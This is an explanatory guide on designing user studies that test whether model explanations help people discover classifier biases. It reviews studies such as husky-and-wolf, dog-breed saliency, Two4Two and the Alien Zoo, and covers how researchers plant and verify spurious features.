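# Designing user studies that test whether explanations help people find a model's biases

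## What the study has to measure

In a user study of bias discovery, people look at how a machine-learning model behaves, usually with explanations of its outputs, and then say which input features the model relies on. Developers of explanation methods often recommend them by claiming that explanations let people catch a model that works for the wrong reasons. Because this claim is about what people can do, it has to be tested with people.

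### Classifiers, biases and explanations

Most of the models in these studies are image classifiers. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a confidence score. To train it, developers give a program a set of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels match the ones given. The classifier can learn to use any feature that tends to appear with a label in those pictures. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a training set in which every bird appears against a blue sky. A classifier trained on it can score well by detecting the sky instead of the bird. The link between sky and "bird" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A classifier that depends on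 this link has a model bias, which is a systematic reliance on a feature that should not decide its output.

Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, for example, was socially discriminatory, favouring white people over people of colour. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary users discovered this, apparently by looking at how the algorithm cropped their pictures.

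Test accuracy will not expose a bias if the test data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a text classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts and 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. It used words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheist group.

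Explanations are supposed to reveal such biases, and four kinds are relevant here. A feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance. For images, researchers display the scores as a saliency map. LIME, a well-known method of this kind introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts a picture into patches, greys out random subsets of them, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. For a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network gave its highest score, 0.32, to "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard as the source of the mistake.

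A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that shows what would change the output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a face that a classifier labels "not smiling", edited until the label becomes "smiling". If the edit changes the mouth, the classifier is using a relevant feature, but if it changes something unrelated to smiling, the classifier may have learned a shortcut.

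Concept-based explanations use properties that people can name. For example, software compares a classifier's internal activations on a picture of a zebra with the activation pattern that represents "stripes". A strong match suggests that stripes helped to produce the label.

An example-based explanation consists of other inputs. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed a photograph of a plate of food beside four other plates that a simulated AI treated as similar, and left the viewer to work out what they had in common. The simplest version is a set of images shown with the model's outputs. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) chose this as the baseline that other explanations should beat.

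People have to infer a bias from these explanations. A saliency map marks patches of one photograph, and a person who concludes from it that the classifier relies on snow is making a claim about the classifier's behaviour in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call knowledge of general patterns global and knowledge of the reasons for a single decision local, and they suggest that detecting bias requires the global kind. Many explanations are local, so study participants have to generalise from them and can do so incorrectly.

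### The husky-and-wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the experiment that later researchers keep returning to. To test whether people could recognise a bad classifier, they built one. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

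The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels and no explanations. The classifier labelled eight correctly, but it labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

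Before the explanations, 12 of the 27 had mentioned it. Afterwards 25 had. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

The researchers knew the right answer because they had put the snow there, and the students had to come up with it in their own words. Those are important strengths, but the study has no control group. The same people looked at the same ten pictures twice. By the second round they had spent longer with the pictures and knew what the question was, and they could take its repetition as a hint that their first answer had missed something. The two errors already pointed to the snow, and 12 students had identified it without explanations. A second group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how many of the extra 13 would have identified it anyway. The explanations probably helped, since a second look alone is unlikely to have raised the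 count from 12 to 25, but the study can't show how much.

The scoring was also lenient. A student who mentioned snow counted as correct whatever else they listed, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that in the first round all of the students speculated about other patterns as well. They report that students were much more certain about the snow after seeing the explanations, but the count of 25 does not measure certainty. It would be the same if some students had only added snow as one more guess.

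### Trust, deployment, prediction, discovery

Ribeiro and colleagues asked students both whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and the answers show that distrusting a classifier and identifying its fault don't always go together. Before the explanations, 17 students did not trust the classifier but only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it without naming its fault. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student mentioned snow and trusted it anyway.

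Trust and liking are the easiest outcomes to measure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates subjective from objective understanding. Researchers measure subjective understanding by how much people agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm", while objective understanding needs a task that people can fail. People's sense that they understand is a poor guide to whether they do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found that users' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped them work out the model's behaviour.

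Buçinca and colleagues found something similar on a decision task. Their participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded some percentage, with a recommendation from a simulated AI and an explanation. The explanation showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants caught the AI's errors better with the similar plates, but they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. If trust had been the measure of success, the misleading explanations would have scored higher.

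Trust ratings may indicate whether people will pay attention to an explanation when they don't have to. But the ratings contain no hypothesis about the model, so researchers can't score them as right or wrong.

Asking participants whether a model is fit to deploy seems to tie their answers to a decision that matters. Adebayo and colleagues built their user study on this question. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning, and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The classifiers sorted dogs into ten breeds. One was normal. Another was trained on pictures whose backgrounds the researchers had replaced so that each breed always appeared with the same scene, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, blue sky for Chihuahuas and a canyon for beagles. A third had learned from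 randomly assigned labels, and a fourth had random values in its last layer. In a fifth condition, the normal classifier had to label breeds that were not in its training data. Participants saw four dogs at a time, each with the classifier's label and a saliency map from one of three attribution methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients). They rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason, either from a list of four or in their own words.

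| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, median (mean) | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious-background model, median (mean) | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, participants rated the biased classifier lower than the normal one, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the medians are equal and the biased classifier has the slightly higher mean. Adebayo and colleagues report no test of that difference, so it is best read as no sign that participants detected the bias. Participants' reasons are more informative than their ratings. For the biased classifier, a majority with each method said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. For the normal one, 30% of participants with Gradient and 40% with SmoothGrad said that it did. Participants firmly rejected a classifier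 that had learned from random labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1), overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. The biased classifier gave them fewer wrong predictions to go on, because the researchers tested it on pictures with the same planted backgrounds.

Many participants had therefore noticed something, but a person can choose "It did not highlight what I expected" without suspecting that the model relies on the background. A rating of 3 is even harder to interpret, because it could come from someone who missed the bias or from someone who saw it and didn't mind it. Sixt and colleagues saw the second case in pilots for their own study, which used Two4Two, a set of computer-generated pictures of two invented animals. Participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. That may be reasonable, since whether a flaw disqualifies a model depends on how it will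 be used and on the person's standards. A question about deployment measures those judgments together with what the person believes about the model.

Another option is to have participants predict the model's output on new inputs, which gives every trial a right answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation and pair it with counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) turned the husky-and-wolf test into a prediction task. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's labels, with or without explanations, and then predicted its labels for new ones. In the version that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes, they studied five pictures and predicted the labels of seven others. The test pictures came without explanations because these might have given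 the label away.

If the classifier were right on every test picture, a participant could get full marks by naming the animal and ignoring the classifier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the researchers therefore chose test cases so that the classifier gets half of them wrong, which lowers the score from this strategy to 50%.

People can predict a classifier's outputs well without knowing which feature it responds to. Someone who thinks the husky-and-wolf classifier responds to snow and someone who thinks it responds to any pale area at the bottom of the frame will make the same predictions on most of the photographs, but only one of them would be right about a husky on a white carpet. A person may also be right about one bias and still predict badly, because the classifier weighs several other features. Sixt and colleagues consider forward prediction very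 challenging for this reason and cite the low accuracy of participants in an earlier study. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, only two combinations of method and test, LIME on tabular data and a prototype method in counterfactual tests, clearly improved people's predictions.

A prediction task also makes people study the AI, which they may not do when making their own decision. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, participants who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the similar plates, whereas those who had to judge the food themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists.

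In a bias-discovery task, participants have to come up with their own hypotheses about which features the model relies on. Sixt and colleagues argue for this kind of task because the answers reflect what people think is important, lay people can do it, and the researcher can check each answer against the model's behaviour. They contrast it with tasks that test only whether people can read an explanation. For example, a participant can correctly say which property changes across a series of edited faces without learning anything about the classifier.

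Of the four outcomes this is the only one that a false belief about the model's features reliably spoils, and it is the right primary measure for a claim about finding biases. It has gaps of its own. The Two4Two pilots show that knowing about a bias need not lead anyone to object to it. Nor does it show that people can repair the model, which is a separate task with its own studies: in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark the concepts that a classifier should not be using so that the researchers can remove them. (The instructions introduce the problem with wolves and snow.)

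A correct answer may not show that an explanation helped a participant discover a bias, since the participant may have already suspected it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible spurious signal, provided the practitioner already knows of the signal. Its user study told one group about possible signals and left the other uninformed. Confirming a suspected bias is easier than discovering an unknown one, and a question that mentions the feature can reduce the task to confirmation.

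### How close to real use

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, which make it easier to compare the choices in a bias-discovery study. The top level, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do real tasks. For instance, doctors might make diagnoses with the system, or experts might do a shortened version of their own work. This directly tests the system on its intended use, but it takes a lot of time and effort and requires experts who are willing to take part.

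Human-grounded evaluation, which includes forward simulation, has lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than experts, and the researcher can control factors such as the complexity of the task.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it uses, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model, or when a method is still immature.

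Adebayo and colleagues worked at two of these levels in the same paper and got conflicting results. In a test without participants, they compared saliency maps for a bird-and-dog classifier trained on planted backgrounds with reference maps of where the importance should lie. Against one reference, the 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers concluded that the maps did identify the background. Against a cruder reference, with all the weight on the background and none on the animal, the scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.70, so the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Participants who looked at maps for the dog-breed classifier, which had the same kind of defect, wavered. The maps may well have contained the information, but participants did not reliably use it to reach a decision.

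Most bias-discovery studies belong on the middle level, though some lean towards the level above. The students in the husky-and-wolf study had relevant training but worked on a toy classifier, and the participants in the dog-breed study were only acting as quality testers. A middle-level study is reasonable as long as the simplified task keeps what makes the real one hard, including the fact that nobody tells the user there is a bias to find.

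The study has to meet four requirements. It needs a known answer against which to judge participants' hypotheses, and establishing that answer takes evidence of what the model relies on as well as what the researchers put into its training data. The question must draw out what people believe without giving them the answer. The study also needs a comparison with the model's outputs alone, because people can work out a good deal from those. Finally, participants must be able to finish the task while they are still paying attention. These requirements conflict. Natural photographs make the task more like real use but make the answer harder to know, and a question that gives nothing away produces free text that somebody then has to judge.

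## Choosing data that participants have no prior knowledge of

Another drawback of natural photographs is that participants already know a good deal about the things in them. This domain knowledge can distort the result of a bias-discovery study in two directions.

A participant may guess the bias without the explanation. Many people associate wolves with snow, so they may suggest snow as soon as someone asks how a classifier recognises wolves. In the husky-and-wolf study, some of the students who named the background without explanations may have been thinking only of where wolves live. Such guesses raise the scores of every group, including one without explanations, so explanations can improve scores by less.

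Domain knowledge can also lower a participant's score, because they may assume that the model reasons as they do. Someone who recognises a horse by its head and legs may assume that a classifier does too, even if the classifier is responding to the fence behind the horse.

Domain knowledge helps participants find a planted bias they would expect, but makes an unexpected one harder to find. Researchers who use familiar data can therefore make the same explanation look better or worse by planting a different bias.

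### Belief projection

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tested whether people assume that a model reasons like them, which the paper calls belief projection. Participants saw 89 photographs and were asked which of two labels a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, had given to each. One label was always correct. The other was the classifier's answer if it had made a mistake, and otherwise a class it often confused with the right one. The classifier had misclassified 59 of the photographs, so a participant who assumed it was always right would have scored 34%.

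The 41 participants who saw no explanations picked the correct label in 73% of trials. Another 46 saw each photograph with a saliency map. The maps improved participants' predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, but made predictions slightly worse when it was right. The quality of the maps varied, and on 33 of the 89 photographs participants did worse with the map than without it.

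Yang and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people compare a saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves. They express this with Bayes' rule. For a photograph *x*, a saliency map *e* and a candidate label *c*, the probability that a person thinks the classifier chose *c* is

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

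Here *P(c | x)* is what people expect before they see the map, which the researchers took from the group without explanations. The other term measures how well the map fits the label in people's eyes:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P))\right]$$

The researchers had other participants circle the regions of each photograph that mattered for a given label, then averaged the drawings to obtain *e^P*. The similarity *sim* equals 1 when the saliency map and the average drawing have the same pattern. λ, the only number fitted to the data, sets how quickly belief falls as they diverge. In one trial, people without an explanation leaned towards "toaster", but those who saw the map correctly concluded that the classifier had answered "quill". According to the theory, this was because the map looked more like what people would circle for a quill than for a toaster.

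The theory's predictions of participants' accuracy correlated at 0.86 with their actual accuracy across the photographs. The theory also predicted responses better than a version that ignored the maps and used only people's prior expectations.

The 73% figure alone is weak evidence for projection, because people might instead believe that image classifiers are accurate. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) also found that people predict a classifier better when it is right, and derives a prediction that could separate the two accounts. If people project, they should be especially good at predicting the classifier's correct answers for categories they know well. The drawings are stronger evidence, because they record what one group of people considered important and helped predict how a different group would interpret the maps.

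Projection is a bigger problem when participants look for biases than when they predict labels, because someone who assumes that a biased model uses sensible features starts with the wrong answer.

### Everyday photographs

Most researchers recruit lay people, so they need pictures that lay people can recognise, and they often choose animals. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a neural network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. They chose not to train the network to the highest possible accuracy because they wanted to see whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

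For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar pictures from the training data. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported one that wasn't there in another three. Half of the participants saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, and half of each group also saw the network's scores. Nobody saw a map for the photograph on which they had to predict the network's output. Participants also listed two or three features that they thought the network was sensitive to and two or three that they thought it ignored. They received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

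Participants with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for participants without them (p = 0.045). The scores made no significant difference. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, people overestimated the network. They predicted a correct output in 67.3% of cases, but the network was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from this breakdown, because they had not fully balanced the order of the tasks and had included no pictures in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent.

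The saliency maps shifted people's hypotheses towards features that a map could highlight. The researchers sorted the features that participants listed into those a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, and general properties of the picture, such as its colour, background or lighting. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features mentioned with maps and 54.6% without them. People who saw maps of horses wrote more about legs, outlines, tails and bellies and less about colour and background.

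One category of answers was "Equipment", which covered items such as saddles and leashes. Schuessler and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, later wrote that some participants had begun to reason about specific horse-riding equipment, which they took as a sign that some people had more domain knowledge than others. The evidence for this is weak, since the study did not measure anyone's experience with horses and most people can name a saddle. But the example shows why familiar data cause trouble. A participant who wrote "saddle" might have known about riding, noticed saddles in the pictures or found something the network really used. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no ground truth about whether the network relied on saddles.

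Existing photographs also make that ground truth hard to establish. To test whether people can tell that a label depends on the background, a researcher needs to be able to change the background without changing anything else.

### Radiographs and pasted backgrounds

Medical images are difficult to use for this purpose. Few lay people have beliefs about what a radiograph should look like, but most also can't describe what they see in one. Schuessler and colleagues point out that such images mean something only to experts, whom researchers often can't recruit. Experts also have the strongest prior beliefs about their subject, so they suit a study of how explanations work in practice, but not one that tries to keep domain knowledge out.

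Researchers can also use real photographs and control one part of them. For the BAM dataset, published in 2019, Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim cut objects out of one picture and pasted them onto the background of another. If a researcher pastes dogs onto bamboo forests throughout the training data, a classifier may learn to rely on bamboo. The researcher can then easily make test pictures with the same dog on a different background.

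BAM was a tool for testing explanation methods by computer, and it works less well with people. A dog in a bamboo forest looks odd, and wondering why it is there draws a participant's attention to the background. Sixt and colleagues reject the dataset for user studies for this reason, and because it would be difficult to plant more than one bias in it. Schuessler and colleagues add that the artificial look removes the one major advantage of natural images. Neither group reports testing how often viewers become suspicious. A designer could easily do this by showing people the pictures without mentioning a model and asking what they notice. The same worry applies to Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study.

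### Two4Two

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt concluded that they needed pictures of something nobody had seen before. Their Two4Two library generates images of two abstract animals, called Peeky (originally Peaky) and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks: four in a row form the spine, and two at each end, one above the spine and one below, serve as legs. The library's name comes from this arrangement of two, four and two.

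Peekies and Stretchies differ in the position of their legs. Both have one pair in a fixed, extended position, while the other pair can slide inwards or outwards along the spine. A number between 0 and 1 describes the position of the sliding pair, which is level with the last block of the spine at 0.5. Peekies have values up to 0.52, with the legs mostly moved inwards, and Stretchies have values from 0.48, with the legs moved outwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52, an animal is equally likely to be either, so a classifier can only beat chance by using another attribute that differs between the animals. This overlap makes the classifier more likely to learn any bias the researchers have planted.

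Researchers can set several other attributes separately:

- the colour of the animal, from red to blue
- the colour of the background, also from red to blue
- the shape of the blocks, from cubes to spheres
- the animal's posture, which combines a bend in the spine with three angles of rotation
- the animal's position in the picture

All of these attributes vary continuously. A researcher plants a bias by linking one of them to the type of animal, for instance by making Stretchies red more often than Peekies.

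Sixt and colleagues wanted a dataset that participants could become experts on within a few minutes, which is possible because a few examples are enough to explain the difference between the animals. They also wanted to be able to plant several biases that people would find difficult to spot. Schuessler and colleagues checked whether the biases were difficult to spot by showing 30 people a grid of images sorted by the classifier's output and asking them to rate statements about what it had learned. The classifier used leg position and two planted biases, colour and rotation. Leg position was obvious to 83% of participants, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias.

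The remaining goal was to make the images hard for existing explanation methods. An animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same pixels, so a saliency map that highlights the animal doesn't show which one the classifier uses. Leg position is a relation between blocks in different parts of the picture, so a method that analyses small patches separately can't express it. Sixt and colleagues argue that real data have both properties. In photographs of faces, for example, the features that indicate race overlap with those that indicate gender.

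Participants have no prior knowledge of the subject of Two4Two, but they still form beliefs about it from the tutorial, which teaches them that leg position distinguishes the animals. A participant who assumes that the classifier uses the same rule will correctly say that it uses leg position. In Sixt and colleagues' main study, 86% of the participants who saw only images sorted by the classifier's output gave that answer, and some of them may have got it from the tutorial.

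Participants also have assumptions about how computers make decisions. Some of Sixt and colleagues' participants reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both types. They assumed that a classifier follows strict rules, but this one treated colour as a matter of degree. Most of these participants missed the colour bias.

### The Alien Zoo

Invented data can also be numbers instead of pictures. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used an online game to test counterfactual explanations on people who know nothing about the subject. The player looks after a pack of small aliens called shubs and feeds them leaves from five plants, which differ only in colour. A meal can contain up to six leaves of each plant. Good meals make the pack grow and bad ones make it shrink, but players can't tell from the instructions which meals are good.

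A hidden rule determined how much the pack grew. In the first experiment, the pack grew more as the number of leaves from plant 2 rose from one to five, provided that the meal had one or two leaves from plant 4 and at least four from plant 5. The pattern didn't hold for six leaves from plant 2, so players couldn't succeed just by choosing the maximum. Only about one in eight possible meals meets the conditions on plants 4 and 5. The researchers trained a decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, on data generated from the hidden rule. The tree's score for each meal added up to ten shubs to the pack or removed up to ten, but a pack could not shrink below two.

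Players started with 20 shubs and chose 12 meals. After every second meal, all players saw a summary of their last two choices and the results. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each choice, which showed a different meal that would have produced a better result. The researchers computed these meals from the decision tree instead of writing them by hand, so the explanations had the flaws of a real method.

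Kuhl and colleagues recorded the size of the pack and how long players took over each meal. Afterwards they asked players which plants had mattered, which had not, and how useful the feedback was. The question about plants comes closest to testing bias discovery, because players have to identify the features the model relies on.

The first experiment had 39 participants after the researchers removed those who failed attention and effort checks. By the last round, every player without counterfactuals had a pack of only two shubs. The other group's packs grew, and the difference was significant from the ninth round. Players with counterfactuals also classified the five plants better, averaging 3.0 correct when asked which were relevant and 3.2 when asked which were irrelevant. The others averaged 1.9 and 2.4, where guessing would give 2.5.

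The control group had done so badly that the researchers repeated the experiment with an easier rule, which left out the condition on plant 5. This time, with 43 participants, some of those without counterfactuals learned to grow their packs. The group with counterfactuals still had larger packs from the fifth round onwards, but the two groups were now about equally good at classifying the plants (3.2 against 3.0 for relevant plants, and 2.8 against 2.9 for irrelevant ones).

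Every player with counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, but only 57% of the others did, a difference these averages don't show. A designer interested in one planted bias should therefore report answers about that feature separately from the total.

Pack size has a weakness as a measure of understanding, because each counterfactual contains a better meal. A player can copy it, watch the pack grow and never work out which plants made the difference. A second study illustrates how far apart feeding and understanding can be. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used the same game to compare two ways of computing counterfactuals. The "closest" kind makes the smallest change to the player's meal that would improve the result. It minimises

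$$\ell(h(x_{cf}), y') + C \cdot \theta(x_{cf}, x)$$

where *x* is the player's meal, *x_cf* is the suggested one, *h* is the model and *y′* is the desired result. The first term penalises suggestions that miss this result, and the second penalises distance from the original meal, with *C* setting the balance between them. The "plausible" kind adds the requirement that the suggested meal must appear in the training data. The idea is to prevent suggestions that are mathematically close to the input but unrealistic.

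In this version, a meal had to satisfy only one of the conditions on plants 4 and 5. The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to help more, but among the 74 of 100 recruits who passed the quality checks, those given the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs. The difference was small overall and significant only in the last two rounds.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they classified the plants. The plausible group got slightly more of the relevant plants right than the closest group (3.2 versus 2.9), and only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing on these plants. A researcher who had measured only pack size would have recommended closest counterfactuals, although the players who received them were no better at saying what the model used.

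An invented setting doesn't guarantee that people will learn. Kuhl and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, in which what-if explanations gave people no advantage. The system in that experiment was also abstract, with inputs called A, B and C and outputs called a and b. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that their players did better because they had a goal and could try out what they learned between rounds of feedback. The two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this, but the possibility is a reason to give invented data a simple story.

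### What invented data cost

When participants have no expectations about the data, a study can't test whether an explanation can correct mistaken expectations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, saliency maps helped when the classifier was wrong, which is when the reasons for its prediction were most likely to differ from those people would have given. In real use, a doctor or a loan officer has firm beliefs about which features matter, and an explanation may have to overturn them. A study with Two4Two or the Alien Zoo could therefore underrate an explanation that is good at showing that a model relies on a surprising feature, or overrate one that people would dismiss in a field they knew.

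Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausible counterfactuals had no advantage in the Alien Zoo because players had no picture of the alien world, so every suggested meal seemed equally likely to them. Players could also change any plant without affecting the others, whereas a bank customer knows that they can't become younger and that a higher income also affects savings. The result may well be different for people who can recognise an unrealistic suggestion.

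Researchers who invent a dataset also have to decide how visible each feature will be. In an experiment with 43 participants, Sixt and colleagues found that 74% identified a bias in the shape of the blocks but only 49% identified one in the animals' colour, even though the classifier relied more on colour. They had spread the colours more evenly between the animals, which made that bias harder to see. The 49% rate therefore depends on the researchers' settings as well as people's abilities, and is a poor guide to how often people would find a bias in real data. Comparisons between explanations are safer because all groups see the same images, but they can still depend on the settings, and Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that a different configuration might have changed their results.

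Findings from such data may not transfer to natural images. Sixt and colleagues say they designed Two4Two to reproduce difficulties found in real data. They argue that a method that does poorly on it would probably also do poorly on natural images with spatially overlapping features. This argument covers only failures, so it gives no reason to expect a method that succeeds on Two4Two to succeed elsewhere.

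Part of the argument is convincing. In their study, 59 people saw concept-based explanations, which highlighted regions of the images, and judged only 32% of the attributes correctly, when random answers would have scored 50%. One of them complained that the highlighting covered the animal but not the background, so the reason could be colour, shape or rotation. This problem didn't arise because the animals were invented, since a highlighted face would leave the same doubt about age, sex and skin colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues' results on natural photographs are consistent with this, since their participants wrote less about colour when they had saliency maps. However, nobody had measured whether colour affected that network's predictions, so the maps may have drawn attention away from either an important feature or an irrelevant one.

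But overlapping features can't account for the whole failure. The concept group did worst on the background, which doesn't overlap with the animal. Only 19% correctly called it irrelevant. On leg position, 46% were correct, compared with 86% of people who saw only the sorted images. The concepts were only weakly related to the classifier's output (the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.34), and a different classifier might have yielded better ones. Familiarity could also matter, because people can recognise and name stripes or snow in a set of highlighted patches much more easily than parts of an abstract animal. A concept-based method might therefore fail on Two4Two and still be useful on photographs.

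The reply is sound for one specific weakness, which is that highlighting a region doesn't identify the property that matters. It isn't enough to judge a method in general. To do that, researchers would need to test the same explanations on natural images in which they had planted and measured a bias with overlapping features.

### Checking what participants already believe

It is worth finding out what people believe about the data before they see any output from the model. The simplest way is to show them some of the images with their true labels and ask which features a computer program would probably use to tell the classes apart. If many people name the planted bias, it will be hard to know whether participants in the study discovered it or guessed it, so the designer should plant a different one. If almost everyone names the same wrong feature, the designer can later check how many participants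 in each group still name it after seeing the explanations.

It is safer to ask this question of people from the same population who are not taking part in the study. Kuhl and colleagues note that players may form a faulty hypothesis early and then look only for evidence that confirms it. Asking participants to write down a guess at the start could encourage them to do this.

Yang and colleagues' drawing task is an alternative for images, but it needs two changes. The first is to tell all participants to circle the regions that they believe "the robot" attended to. Yang and colleagues told only one group to do this and told the other simply to circle the object, which doesn't show what people believe about the model. The second is to catch inattentive participants with a separate attention check. The original study instead excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the average,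 which removed 95 of the 160 people who had circled the object. In a study of prior beliefs, this would also remove anyone with an unusual idea, including someone who had guessed the bias.

Another pilot group can look at the model's outputs without explanations, as Schuessler and colleagues' 30 participants did. Explanations can't improve detection much if nearly everyone already finds the bias, and if hardly anyone does, the bias may be too faint for explanations to help. Schuessler and colleagues considered detection by about half of the participants a good level.

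People can have expectations even about invented features. They may assume, for example, that green leaves are healthier than red ones. Kuhl and colleagues randomised the order of the plant colours for each player. A designer using Two4Two could train a second classifier with the colour bias reversed and give each classifier to half of the participants. If one version is much easier than the other, people are bringing some expectation about colour to the task.

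When a study has to use familiar photographs, the designer can ask participants at the end about relevant experience, such as whether they ride horses. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, comparing the answers of riders and non-riders would have shown whether participants mentioned saddles because of domain knowledge.

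## Planting a bias and checking that the model uses it

A feature can accompany a label in every training picture without the model using it. If all the dogs in a training set stand on grass, a classifier may learn to detect either the grass or the shape of a dog, since either would give it the right labels. Sixt and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on the network's architecture, the training process and even the random values the network starts with. A researcher who plants a bias in the data therefore has to show that the model uses it. Otherwise, the researcher might mark a participant wrong for correctly saying that the model ignores the grass.

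The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a feature that should not matter and make it correlate with the label in the training data.
2. Train the model.
3. Take inputs that were not in the training data and change that feature, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Measure how much the model's output changes.

Changing one feature at a time is a more precise way to find out what a model uses than only observing its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues only observed how their husky-and-wolf classifier labeled new photographs, so they could not tell whether it used the snow or the light background. Replacing the snow with pale sand, without changing the animal, would have shown which one it used.

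Saliency maps can't establish whether the model uses the planted bias, because relying on them assumes that the explanations work, which is what the study is supposed to test. The maps can also be wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* added a hospital tag to pictures, gave them to classifiers that did not rely on the tag, and compared the resulting saliency maps with a map that put all the importance on the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for four attribution methods and three datasets ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Someone who trusted those maps could have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used the tag.

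### Giving the model a reason to use the feature

A model is more likely to use a planted feature if the feature helps it get more answers right. In Two4Two, a planted feature can help with pictures whose leg positions fall between 0.48 and 0.52, a narrow band that Peekies and Stretchies share. If leg positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 4% of the pictures fall in this band, and a classifier that used only leg position would get half of those wrong.

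Sixt and colleagues planted a colour bias in this band by making Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Colour therefore gave the classifier information that it could not get from the legs. The bias gradually faded further from the band, until the distribution of colours was the same for both animals.

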